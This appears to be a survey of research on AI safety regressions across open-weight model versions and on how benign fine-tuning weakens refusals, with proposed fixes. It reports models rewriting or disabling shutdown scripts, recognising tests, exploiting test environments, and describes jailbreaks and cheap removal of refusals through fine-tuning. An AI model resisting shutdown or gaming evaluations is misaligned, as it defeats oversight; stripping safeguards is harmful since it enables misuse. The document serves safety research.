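Comparing two versions can also miss a loss of safety between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested the security of code written by 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions per family. Five of the families are open-weight: Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. Each model attempted each of 119 programming tasks 100 times. The researchers ran every program twice, once to see whether it worked and once against an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

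In every family, the newest flagship model wrote working and secure code on a single attempt more often than the first one did. Santos de Moura and colleagues also estimated the share of tasks for which fifty attempts would yield a working program but no secure one. Between the first and middle versions, this share rose by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen, 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot. By the newest version, it had fallen below its starting level for Z.ai and no longer differed significantly from that level for Qwen and Moonshot. Comparing only the first and newest versions would therefore miss the increase that affected users of the middle versions.

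The middle Qwen version was Qwen3 Coder, which Alibaba specialised for programming, so the versions in the series differ in purpose as well as release date. Users who pick the latest model can also end up with one built for a different purpose. The study covers insecure code written for well-meaning users, and a model family could start writing more secure code for them while becoming easier to misuse.

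### Losses that an average hides

A new version can be safer overall but less safe in an area that matters to a particular user. Gemma 4 had the lowest overall attack success rate in its family, and its rate for cybercrime was 1.9%, down from Gemma 3's 83.3%. But its rate for misinformation was 52.8%, about three times Gemma 2's 16.7%, although the Gemma 4 figure varied widely between runs. A news site choosing between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 would have had reason to prefer Gemma 2.

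Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by 9.4 percentage points between DeepSeek V3 and V4 Pro. But when the task was to load data from an untrusted source, almost every working program from V4 Pro was insecure, which was worse than before. V4 Pro also did worse on tasks where an attacker can exhaust a computer's resources. Earlier models had solved one such task with a plain text search. The newest flagships from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI used a more flexible search, which made their code more general but also let an attacker supply a pattern that takes extremely long to process. The benchmark has only one or two tasks for some weaknesses, so these results are better read as examples than as rates.

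*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a milder case from tests of emotional support. Between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, the overall score over 159 matched scenarios fell by only 0.03, but the score for restraint in giving advice fell by 0.33. The overall score is an average over nine qualities, so a drop of that size in one of them barely changes it.

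Safety improvements may not carry over from one language to another either. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with harmful prompts in English and several African languages. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, the attack success rate fell from 26.1% to 15.4% in English but went from 15.6% to 16.6% in the African languages. The English result supports the improvement found in the Gemma study, which used different prompts and a different judge. In the African languages, the judge agreed with human annotators on only about 65% of a sample of answers, so the one-point rise is too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign of the improvement seen in English.

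A model can become less safe because it has become more capable. Akinode and colleagues counted off-topic answers separately from refusals, since a model may be harmless only because it misunderstands a harmful request. On one set of Amharic prompts, off-topic answers fell from 50.2% for Grok-3 to 27.4% for Grok-4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. The newer model understood more of the requests and complied with more of them. To account for this, Feng and colleagues pair each risky task with a harmless one that requires the same skills, and count a model's safe behaviour on the risky task only if it can complete the harmless one.

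### The revision of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The fullest outside comparison of two sets of weights under one version name is *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that runs a risk-monitoring platform in China. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, as Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. They agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a report, but an evaluator that hopes for further commissions still has some reason to be lenient.

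Concordia AI tested the model as a black box, sending requests through an online service and seeing only the outputs. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and resistance to jailbreaks. Concordia AI compared 0813 with its predecessor, 0424, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested 0813 with and without additional guardrails.

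It found that safety had "improved substantially" overall since 0424. The new version, 0813, was less capable of covert manipulation, in that its attempts were easier to spot. It refused much more often than 0424 to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less often than the other models. In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It outperformed human baselines on some biology benchmarks.

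The guardrails made a large difference. In tests of whether the model would let itself be shut down, 0813 rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, and guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points. The figures without guardrails are the relevant ones for people who download the weights. If a tester compared the old weights without guardrails to the new weights with them, the model would seem to have improved even if the weights were identical.

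Concordia AI advises particular caution about the shutdown results because the model often recognised that it was being tested. This awareness distorts a comparison between versions less if it affects both equally. If the newer version recognises more tests, some of its improvement may appear only during testing. Concordia AI also found that the model sometimes looked up answers or exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

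AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a related model, the open-weight V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations on it without money or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when it was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun AI likewise cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

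The nearly equal figures of 39% and 40% are probably a coincidence, since the models and tests differ. The two assessments support the conclusion that DeepSeek's newer weights behave better than its older ones in several respects but still often resist shutdown. The drop from 39% to 2% means that changing one instruction can matter more than changing the version, so a comparison is fair only if both versions receive the same wording.

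### Whether old attacks still work

If developers learned from every published attack, old attacks would stop working on new versions. In the Gemma study, attacks mostly failed against other generations, with success rates of 1.4% to 7.9%. But *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, found that a publicly known weakness of DeepSeek-V3.2 persisted in V4 Pro.

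These findings are compatible. The Gemma figures are averages over large collections of attacks, and the automated search had fitted most of these closely to one model. Each collection could hold 288 attacks, so a 1.4% success rate could mean that about four still worked, and a malicious user needs only one. Attacks become widely known partly because they are easy to use and work reliably, so shared attacks are probably more likely to still work on a new version than the average attack from an automated search.

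Low transfer is also poor evidence that Google had fixed the old weaknesses. Attacks on the later Gemma generations rarely worked on Gemma 1 either, although nobody had repaired Gemma 1. More likely, each generation has somewhat different weaknesses. Gemma 3 resisted most of the attacks from Gemma 2's collection but was still easier to attack with new ones.

### How many scenarios a comparison needs

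A *regression test* repeats the same test on a new version to detect a loss of safety. Many published comparisons are too small to detect any but the largest losses. Suppose that a tester runs 40 scenarios on the old version and 40 different ones on the new version, and each version breaks the rules about 30% of the time. The 95% margin of error for the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.20,

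or about 20 percentage points. Violations could rise from 30% to 45%, half as many again, and the tester could not distinguish the rise from luck. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 645 scenarios per version.

The usual remedy is to run both versions on the same scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. Some scenarios are hard for almost any model and others are easy, so if each version were tested on different scenarios, one might get more of the hard ones. When the scenarios are the same, any measured change comes from those where the two versions behave differently. If the versions behave alike in 34 of 40 scenarios and differ in 6, three in each direction, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.15 / 40), or about 12 points. At that rate of disagreement, reducing it to 5 points would take about 230 scenarios.

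Pairing, or testing both versions on the same scenarios, helps more when the versions tend to fail in the same ones. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the margin for MiniMax was about 8 points with pairing and would have been about 19 with separate sets of scenarios. For the small Qwen models, pairing reduced the margin only from about 19 points to between 16 and 17, presumably because the two models failed in different scenarios. Pairing requires nothing extra, so there is little reason not to do it.

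Readers often compare two versions by checking whether their separate margins of error overlap, but this loses the precision gained by testing both on the same scenarios. Li and colleagues give an example with two unrelated models, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B. Their separate intervals overlap (48.7% to 76.2% for Grok and 30.0% to 57.5% for Qwen), but the paired difference is 19.1 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 32.9, so Grok's rate was clearly higher on these scenarios.

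Even a paired test can be too small for "no significant difference" to mean much. It is better to decide in advance how large a rise would be unacceptable, then check whether the test rules it out. With a limit of 5 points, only MiniMax M2.7 passes among the four open-weight successors in the table, because its interval ends at +1.8. The data are compatible with a rise of 9 points for GLM-5.1, 15 for Kimi K2.6 and 21 for Qwen3.6-27B. None of these three has failed, but the test doesn't establish that they are as safe as their predecessors.

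### What a sound regression test contains

A sound regression test compares two sets of weights, each identified by its exact version, such as 0424 and 0813, using the same system prompt, date, tools, numerical precision and judge. If the developer also offers guardrails, the tester runs both versions with and without them and reports the results separately. Published scores for the old version are a poor substitute for rerunning it, because the judge or the software may have changed since.

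Comparing a new version with the one before is much easier with open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them. xAI withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 during Akinode and colleagues' study, which left the results for those models incomplete. Santos de Moura and colleagues had to reuse older results for Gemini 1.5 because Google no longer serves it.

The test needs enough scenarios to detect the smallest loss of safety that would matter. The tester should not choose them because the old version failed them, since almost any successor would look safer on such a set. Known weaknesses sometimes persist, so the test should still include them, but in a separate part with its own score. In another part, the tester should search for attacks from scratch, with equal effort against both versions, and repeat the search several times.

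Testing a model's ability and its responses to harmless requests helps explain a change in its safety score. If violations fall while refusals of harmless requests rise sharply, the new version may only be refusing more requests of all kinds. Violations can also fall because the model can no longer complete the tasks. In that case its behaviour may not have improved, and the violations may return in the next, more capable version.

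Breaking results down by type of harm, language and wording reveals losses in safety that don't show in the overall score. It also produces false alarms. A tester who checks 20 unchanged categories, each with a 5% false-positive rate, will on average find one that appears to have changed. Before drawing a conclusion, the tester can retest that category with new scenarios. Keeping results for every version, not just the latest two, also helps the tester notice a series of small losses or a temporary loss in an intermediate version.

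Almost any developer that can afford to train a large model can also afford a basic paired comparison. Li and colleagues estimate that their whole benchmark, including the judging, cost $1,500 to $2,500 for 21 models, or roughly $70 to $120 per model. Using several hundred scenarios instead of 40 would raise that to perhaps one or two thousand dollars per model, plus the work of writing them. A search for new attacks costs more, and expert testing of biological or cyber risks costs far more. The checklist that Abraham and Bucknall used includes whether a company repeats and republishes its safety evaluation when it updates a model.

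## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety training

Fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless data often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes a model to write code or answer customers' questions won't notice this if it tests only the new skill. The developer's published safety results won't show the change either, because the developer tested the original weights. Researchers agree that the effect exists but disagree about its cause, and therefore about whether careful training can avoid it.

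### The evidence from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

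After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both models. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of image instructions, raised its share from zero to 18.8%. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, so careless training does not explain that model's results.

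Researchers have suggested two reasons why fine-tuning might weaken a model's safety training. The new training might overwrite the old, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Or training a model to be more helpful might make it more willing to help with harmful requests too. The cause matters for repair because a model that can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones has more to relearn than one that can tell them apart but answers both.

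### Weaker refusals without forgetting

The broadest test on newer models provides evidence against forgetting. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For most versions, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They then measured the share of 288 harmful requests that each version answered. In 84 of the 138 versions, this share was at least 10 percentage points higher than in the original model.

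Cao and colleagues used probes to test whether the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe is a simple classifier that makes predictions from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Here, the probes predicted whether a request was harmful. The researchers trained them on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They did this at both the last token of the request and the last token before the model begins its answer.

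At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, even in a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation it kept (rank correlation of -0.87).

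Some change just before the answer is normal after fine-tuning. A probe for the length of the request also lost accuracy there, but its losses matched the weakening of refusals much less closely. Probes can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. When Cao and colleagues used requests from collections that the probes had not been trained on, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so some of the distinction may have faded. But these versions lost much less there than just before the answer.

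### How curvature could steer training into safety

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask why harmless fine-tuning often affects a model's safety. A model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. Earlier experiments suggest that safety depends on only a few directions in this space. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, about d/n of the squared movement would fall in d sensitive directions out of n. For 10 directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 800 million, so harmless fine-tuning would almost never affect safety.

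Their proposed answer is that the path of training bends. An update can start out unrelated to safety and still curve into the sensitive directions. They call the circumstances in which this happens the Alignment Instability Condition. For a single safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests, it uses these symbols:

- θ is the list of all the model's weights, and θ* is that list before fine-tuning.
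- F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's responses on this skill react to small weight changes in each direction. For a small change Δθ, the damage to the skill is about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.
- λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of F, from largest to smallest. Each is the sensitivity along one of the matrix's main directions.
- M is the space formed by the d most sensitive directions, and P keeps only the part of a movement that lies in M.
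- g(θ) is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way.
- ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, so ∇g(θ*)g(θ*) is the initial acceleration of the path.
- λ and γ are minimum values, and ε is a small maximum.

The condition has three parts, in which ‖ ‖ means length:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity:* λ_d ≥ λ, while all the eigenvalues after λ_d add up to at most ε. A few directions hold nearly all the sensitivity.
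2. *Initial orthogonality:* ‖P g(θ*)‖ ≤ ε. The first update hardly touches those directions.
3. *Curvature coupling:* ‖F^½ P ∇g(θ*)g(θ*)‖ ≥ γ. The path nevertheless accelerates into them. (F^½ gives more weight to the more sensitive directions.)

An example with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Both start at 0. Refusal depends only on y, and the damage to it is 50y², so F has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 100, and M is the y-axis. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. At the start, changing x reduces the loss but changing y does nothing, so the first update moves only x and looks harmless. But once x is above zero, raising y also reduces the loss, so training begins to raise y.

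Over training time t, x grows roughly as t and y roughly as t²/2. At t = 0.1, y is about 0.005 and the damage is 0.00125. The damage is about 0.02 at t = 0.2 and about 0.33 at t = 0.4. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, or 2⁴. The acceleration along y is 1, so γ is √100 × 1 = 10. Without the xy term, γ would be 0 and y would never move.

Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power growth for models in general, and conclude that safety loss is inevitable when the condition holds. The derivation assumes that the original model is perfect at the skill and that training takes infinitely small steps, and it covers only early training. The bound on the damage also has an error term that grows with the cube of the distance moved. For small t this term outweighs t⁴, so the fourth-power law holds only if the error term is negligible, as it is in the example.

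The experiments support only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions hold most of the sensitivity. They also scored each fine-tuned model by how far its weights had moved in those directions. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, this score mostly separated harmful and risky datasets from harmless ones, but with LoRA it did not. The score measures where the weights ended up, so it is weak evidence that curvature moved them there. Measuring the curvature coupling would have taken too much computation, so the central claim remains untested.

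Not every fine-tuned model became less safe. Llama-3.2-3B had an average harmfulness score of 1.11 on a five-point scale before fine-tuning, and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or maths problems.

### The route from recognition to refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that the failure occurs near the model's output. In their account, a model learns internal representations of harmful content in pretraining, and safety training then connects these to refusals. Harmless fine-tuning leaves the representations mostly intact but disrupts the connection.

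In one study, fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The study also used Fisher information to measure how sensitive refusals were to weight changes in each layer, before and after fine-tuning. This sensitivity fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one component of the final layer, while the sensitivity of answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Small further updates to that component could therefore disturb refusals much more than knowledge.

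To test whether the final layer causes the change, Guo and colleagues copied its activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. The result is less informative than it looks, because the final layer's activations determine the next word almost directly, so copying them was bound to restore most of the preference.

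The ease of restoring refusals is better evidence that a fine-tuned model can still identify harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn what is harmful. In one model that had received extra safety training before the harmless fine-tuning, starting each answer with an apology reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% with no further training. But an answer that begins with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal whatever the request was, so this reduction may not show that the model identified the harmful requests.

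Cao and colleagues' results fit this account well, since they too found that harmfulness was still readable at the request and that a change appeared just before the answer. Their results differ from this account on where in the network the change begins. In five of their eight models, it was visible by the middle layers, so it is not only a final-layer effect.

The training that Guo and colleagues used was also unusually damaging to general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They describe this loss as mild compared with the loss of safety, but few users would keep a model that scores so close to chance.

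### Which training examples do the damage

A third line of research scores individual training examples by their likely effect on safety. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on harmful data and another on safety data, and used the changes in each copy's weights to define a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and tracked how its weights moved along both directions.

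When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The weights moved quickly early in training, but a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. They moved more slowly later, yet the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues link this to the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original weights where the model stays safe and outside which safety collapses.

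Their risk score measures how much more a single training step on an example would move the weights towards danger than towards safety. They ranked harmless examples by this score, selected five groups of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, attack success ranged from 71.3% for the highest-risk group to 2.6% for the lowest. Scores calculated on the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the groups correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

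Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used a simpler measure, the size of the gradient each example produces. The gradient is largest where the model's own answer would differ most from the one in the data, often because the data's answer is terse and the model's would be long. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on different fifths of the Dolly dataset. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% after training on those with medium gradients.

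Bach and colleagues suspect that large gradients reverse part of the safety training and pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Models trained on examples that produce large gradients did give outputs closer to those of the pretrained model. But these gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights than medium gradients did, and only in the final layer.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a behavioural cause: training a model to answer harmless requests that it would otherwise refuse teaches it to replace refusals with answers, and this habit can spread to harmful requests. In their experiments, the habit spread widely only if the model had initially refused many of the training requests and could not fit the data by learning a superficial cue. Two harmless datasets initially triggered refusals 91% and 94% of the time. After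 training on the dataset without such a cue, the model failed to refuse 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 5% after training on the other. These figures come from one training run per dataset and count any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure to refuse.

### Where the explanations agree and compete

The explanations partly address different questions, and all of them could be partly right. Curvature concerns how the weights move, routing concerns what breaks as a result, and the scoring studies try to identify which examples cause the movement. Together with the probe results, they make it unlikely that models simply forget what is harmful.

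The explanations differ on how the damage should unfold. The curvature theory predicts that it starts slowly and then rises steeply. Cao and colleagues followed a subset of runs during training and found that compliance rose quickly and then levelled off. Among the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise was 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50 and 22 after 200. The theory could still hold for the first few steps, before the first measurement. Wang and colleagues also saw the fastest movement in the danger direction at the beginning, as one would expect if the data pushed that way from the outset. Springer and colleagues allow for this simpler case, in which damage begins at once and grows with the square of training time, but curvature isn't needed to explain it.

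Findings also conflict on how much the choice of data matters. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. They conclude that ordinary drift is enough to break refusals. But in the scoring study by Wang and colleagues, 1,000 low-risk examples did almost no harm to Qwen3-8B. The most likely explanation is that the training differed in intensity. Guo and colleagues updated all the weights at a fairly high learning rate, while Wang and colleagues used LoRA. The choice of examples may decide the outcome only when training is gentle, since almost any data will do damage under harsher training.

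*Safety Offset Learning* explains the results for random data less well, since a model refuses few ordinary Alpaca requests to begin with. The paper's own tests found only modest damage from such data. The mechanism it proposes may be real but not the usual cause of the damage to safety training.

Measuring the curvature coupling for many datasets and comparing it with the resulting loss of safety would test the geometric theory directly. For now, routing is the best-supported description of what fine-tuning changes, but why harmless data changes it is still an open question.

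### What determines the size of the loss

*Data.* Cao and colleagues used LoRA to train seven dense models (those that use all their weights for every token). Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18 and on a set of coding instructions in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Narrow tasks are therefore safer on average, but they can still weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on the same maths dataset, GSM8K. Cao and colleagues found none in Llama-3.1-8B, so the training settings probably matter as well.

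The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Qi and colleagues found that higher rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which used harmless examples selected for being unusual, harmfulness rose with the rate and then levelled off. But *DataRx* (2026) found substantial safety losses even at a conservative rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in a Mistral model, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Higher rates also tended to produce better results on the new task, so users have a reason to choose them.

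Full fine-tuning can do most of its damage to safety training within the first 100 examples. In tests by Guo and colleagues, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 75.4% of the time after full fine-tuning on 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. A short LoRA run that leaves refusals intact is therefore poor evidence that a longer one will.

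Full fine-tuning usually weakens safety training more than low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) does. Cao and colleagues found that, after training on instruction data, Llama-3.1-8B answered 34% to 59% of harmful requests with LoRA and 54% to 84% with full fine-tuning. There are exceptions among small models. Springer and colleagues found that training on maths problems made Qwen3-1.7B slightly more harmful with LoRA (3.63 out of 5) than with full fine-tuning (3.42).

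*Model family and size.* Gemma-3-12B lost little of its safety training. Its compliance with harmful requests rose by 10 points or more in only 4 of 15 LoRA runs. After fine-tuning on instruction data, Qwen3-8B answered 23% to 34% of harmful requests and Qwen3-32B answered 13% to 22%. This suggests that size helps somewhat, but the larger model's safety training still weakened in all nine of its instruction-data runs.

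Results also vary with the random seed. Three runs of Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca that differed only in their seed ended at 34%, 47% and 59%, so a user who tests one fine-tuned copy learns little about other copies made with the same training setup.

Measured safety losses can also mislead when fine-tuning damages a model's general ability. A response that isn't a refusal may be too garbled to help anyone. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent responses for which safety judgments were unreliable. The two judges that Cao and colleagues used agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA training but on 93.3% after full fine-tuning.

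### Which findings hold for newer models

The basic effect has now held up on models from 2025. Other early findings have had weaker tests or mixed results.

| Finding | Original model | Latest model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction data weakens refusals | Llama-2-7b-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-32B (Cao and colleagues) | Holds in all nine runs |
| Higher learning rates do more damage | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Mistral (*DataRx*) | Rate still matters, but a low one does not prevent losses |
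| More passes through the data do not always add damage | Llama-2-7b-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | Unclear; larger datasets did add damage |
| Gradient matching finds the riskiest harmless examples | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | Fails on this model, works on some others |
| Malware and fraud are among the areas that weaken most | Llama-2-7b-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo | The same two models | Rests on the 2023 results |

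Gradient matching is a 2024 method for finding harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones. On Qwen3-8B, the group it ranked riskiest did the least damage with both Dolly and Alpaca. On Llama-3.1-8B with Dolly, it ranked all five groups correctly. The contrast with the first row fits the expectation that findings about whether an effect exists hold up longer than findings about which method works best.

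None of these studies fine-tuned the open-weight models that were current in late 2026. Cao and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B only to judge other models' answers. The largest model in the table has 32 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it is uncertain whether the modest benefit of size continues up to the scale of V4 Pro.

Cao and colleagues also leave open how fine-tuning affects the safety of models that reason before they answer. They switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models. They did try a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek's R1, but it almost stopped reasoning after training on instruction data, so they could not tell how much of the change in its answers came from weaker refusals and how much from the missing reasoning.

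### Deliberate removal

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals cheaply. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fifty examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 80.3%. More recent open-weight models are no better protected. Springer and colleagues found that LoRA training on harmful data raised average harmfulness from 1.24 to 4.55 out of 5 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.11 to 4.89 for Llama-3.2-3B. Most users don't need to do the training themselves, because others publish the modified models, such as the widely downloaded "uncensored" copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

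## Ways to keep or restore safety through fine-tuning and version changes

People who fine-tune an open-weight model can choose training data that weakens its refusals less, or repair the model afterwards. When a new version comes out, they or its developer have to carry the safety training over or repeat it. Developers can also try to build safeguards that survive other people's modifications. Researchers have published methods for each, but most tests used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and few covered a change of version.

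### Choosing training data that does less damage

Bach and colleagues, who found that harmless examples with large gradients do the most damage to safety training, built a fine-tuning method that leaves such examples out. It needs no safety data. For each batch of training examples, it has three steps:

1. Calculate the loss on every example, which measures how badly the model predicts the answer. Drop examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. About 68% remain.
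2. Calculate the size of the gradient that each remaining example produces.
3. Train on the examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch.

Choosing from the middle avoids the damaging examples with large gradients, and also those with small gradients, from which the model learns little.

Bach and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune three models on four datasets in turn: general instructions, maths problems, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They measured the attack success rate after each dataset and averaged the results.

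| Model | All examples | Random sample | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Random sampling alone produced between a fifth and a half of the improvement, presumably because the models trained on less data. The rest came from the choice of examples. The protection is incomplete, since attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded more often than before any fine-tuning, when the rate was only 2.1%. Accuracy on the new tasks rose by about two points for Qwen2.5-7B and four for Qwen3-4B, and hardly changed for Llama. The main drawback is that the method takes 51% more computation.

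A user who cares more about safety can instead pick the examples with the smallest gradients. This lowered attack success further, to between 3.0% and 13.3%, but also lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The existing method O-LoRA, which keeps the weight changes for different tasks in separate directions, came close to the new method on Qwen3-4B (6.8%) but not on the other two models.

The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with mid-range gradients, and many were classification tasks. A dataset for training a model to sort customer complaints would consist mostly of short-answer classification examples. The method would still select the examples whose gradients fall in the middle of that dataset's range, but the published tests don't show whether this would protect the model's safety.

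It is also unclear whether a user has to repeat the selection for each new version, because gradients depend on the model that produces them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that filtering data with one Qwen model's gradients improved safety in several model families. But in another of its tests, a warning signal in one model's gradients did not reliably carry over to a different model's responses. A filtered dataset is probably worth reusing on the next version if the user tests the result.

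### Patching a model after fine-tuning

Many users download a derivative that somebody else made and never see its training data. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, present a patch for such models that requires no further training. It has three steps:

1. *Extract.* Run harmful and harmless prompts through the developer's original safety-trained model and record its activations just before it answers. In each layer, subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v.
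2. *Patch.* For selected weight matrices W in that layer, calculate ΔW = λv(vᵀW), where λ sets the strength of the patch. Han and Takahashi used 0.2 for small models and 0.4 for larger ones.
3. *Apply.* Add ΔW to the same matrices in any derivative of the original model. The user can take it out again later.

vᵀW is what the matrix already contributes along the safety direction v, and the patch increases that contribution by the fraction λ. With λ = 0.2, a contribution of 5 becomes 6, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. The patch can therefore strengthen a weakened signal but cannot replace a missing one. Strengthening the signal may be enough in many cases, given the evidence that fine-tuned models can often still recognise harmful requests.

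Han and Takahashi tested the patch on 15 public benchmarks. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on four qualities, with higher scores always better, and a panel of three language models judged the answers. The table gives the average change after patching.

| Model family | Models | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
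| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | -2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | -1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | -4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | -7.6 | -2.5 | -0.4 |

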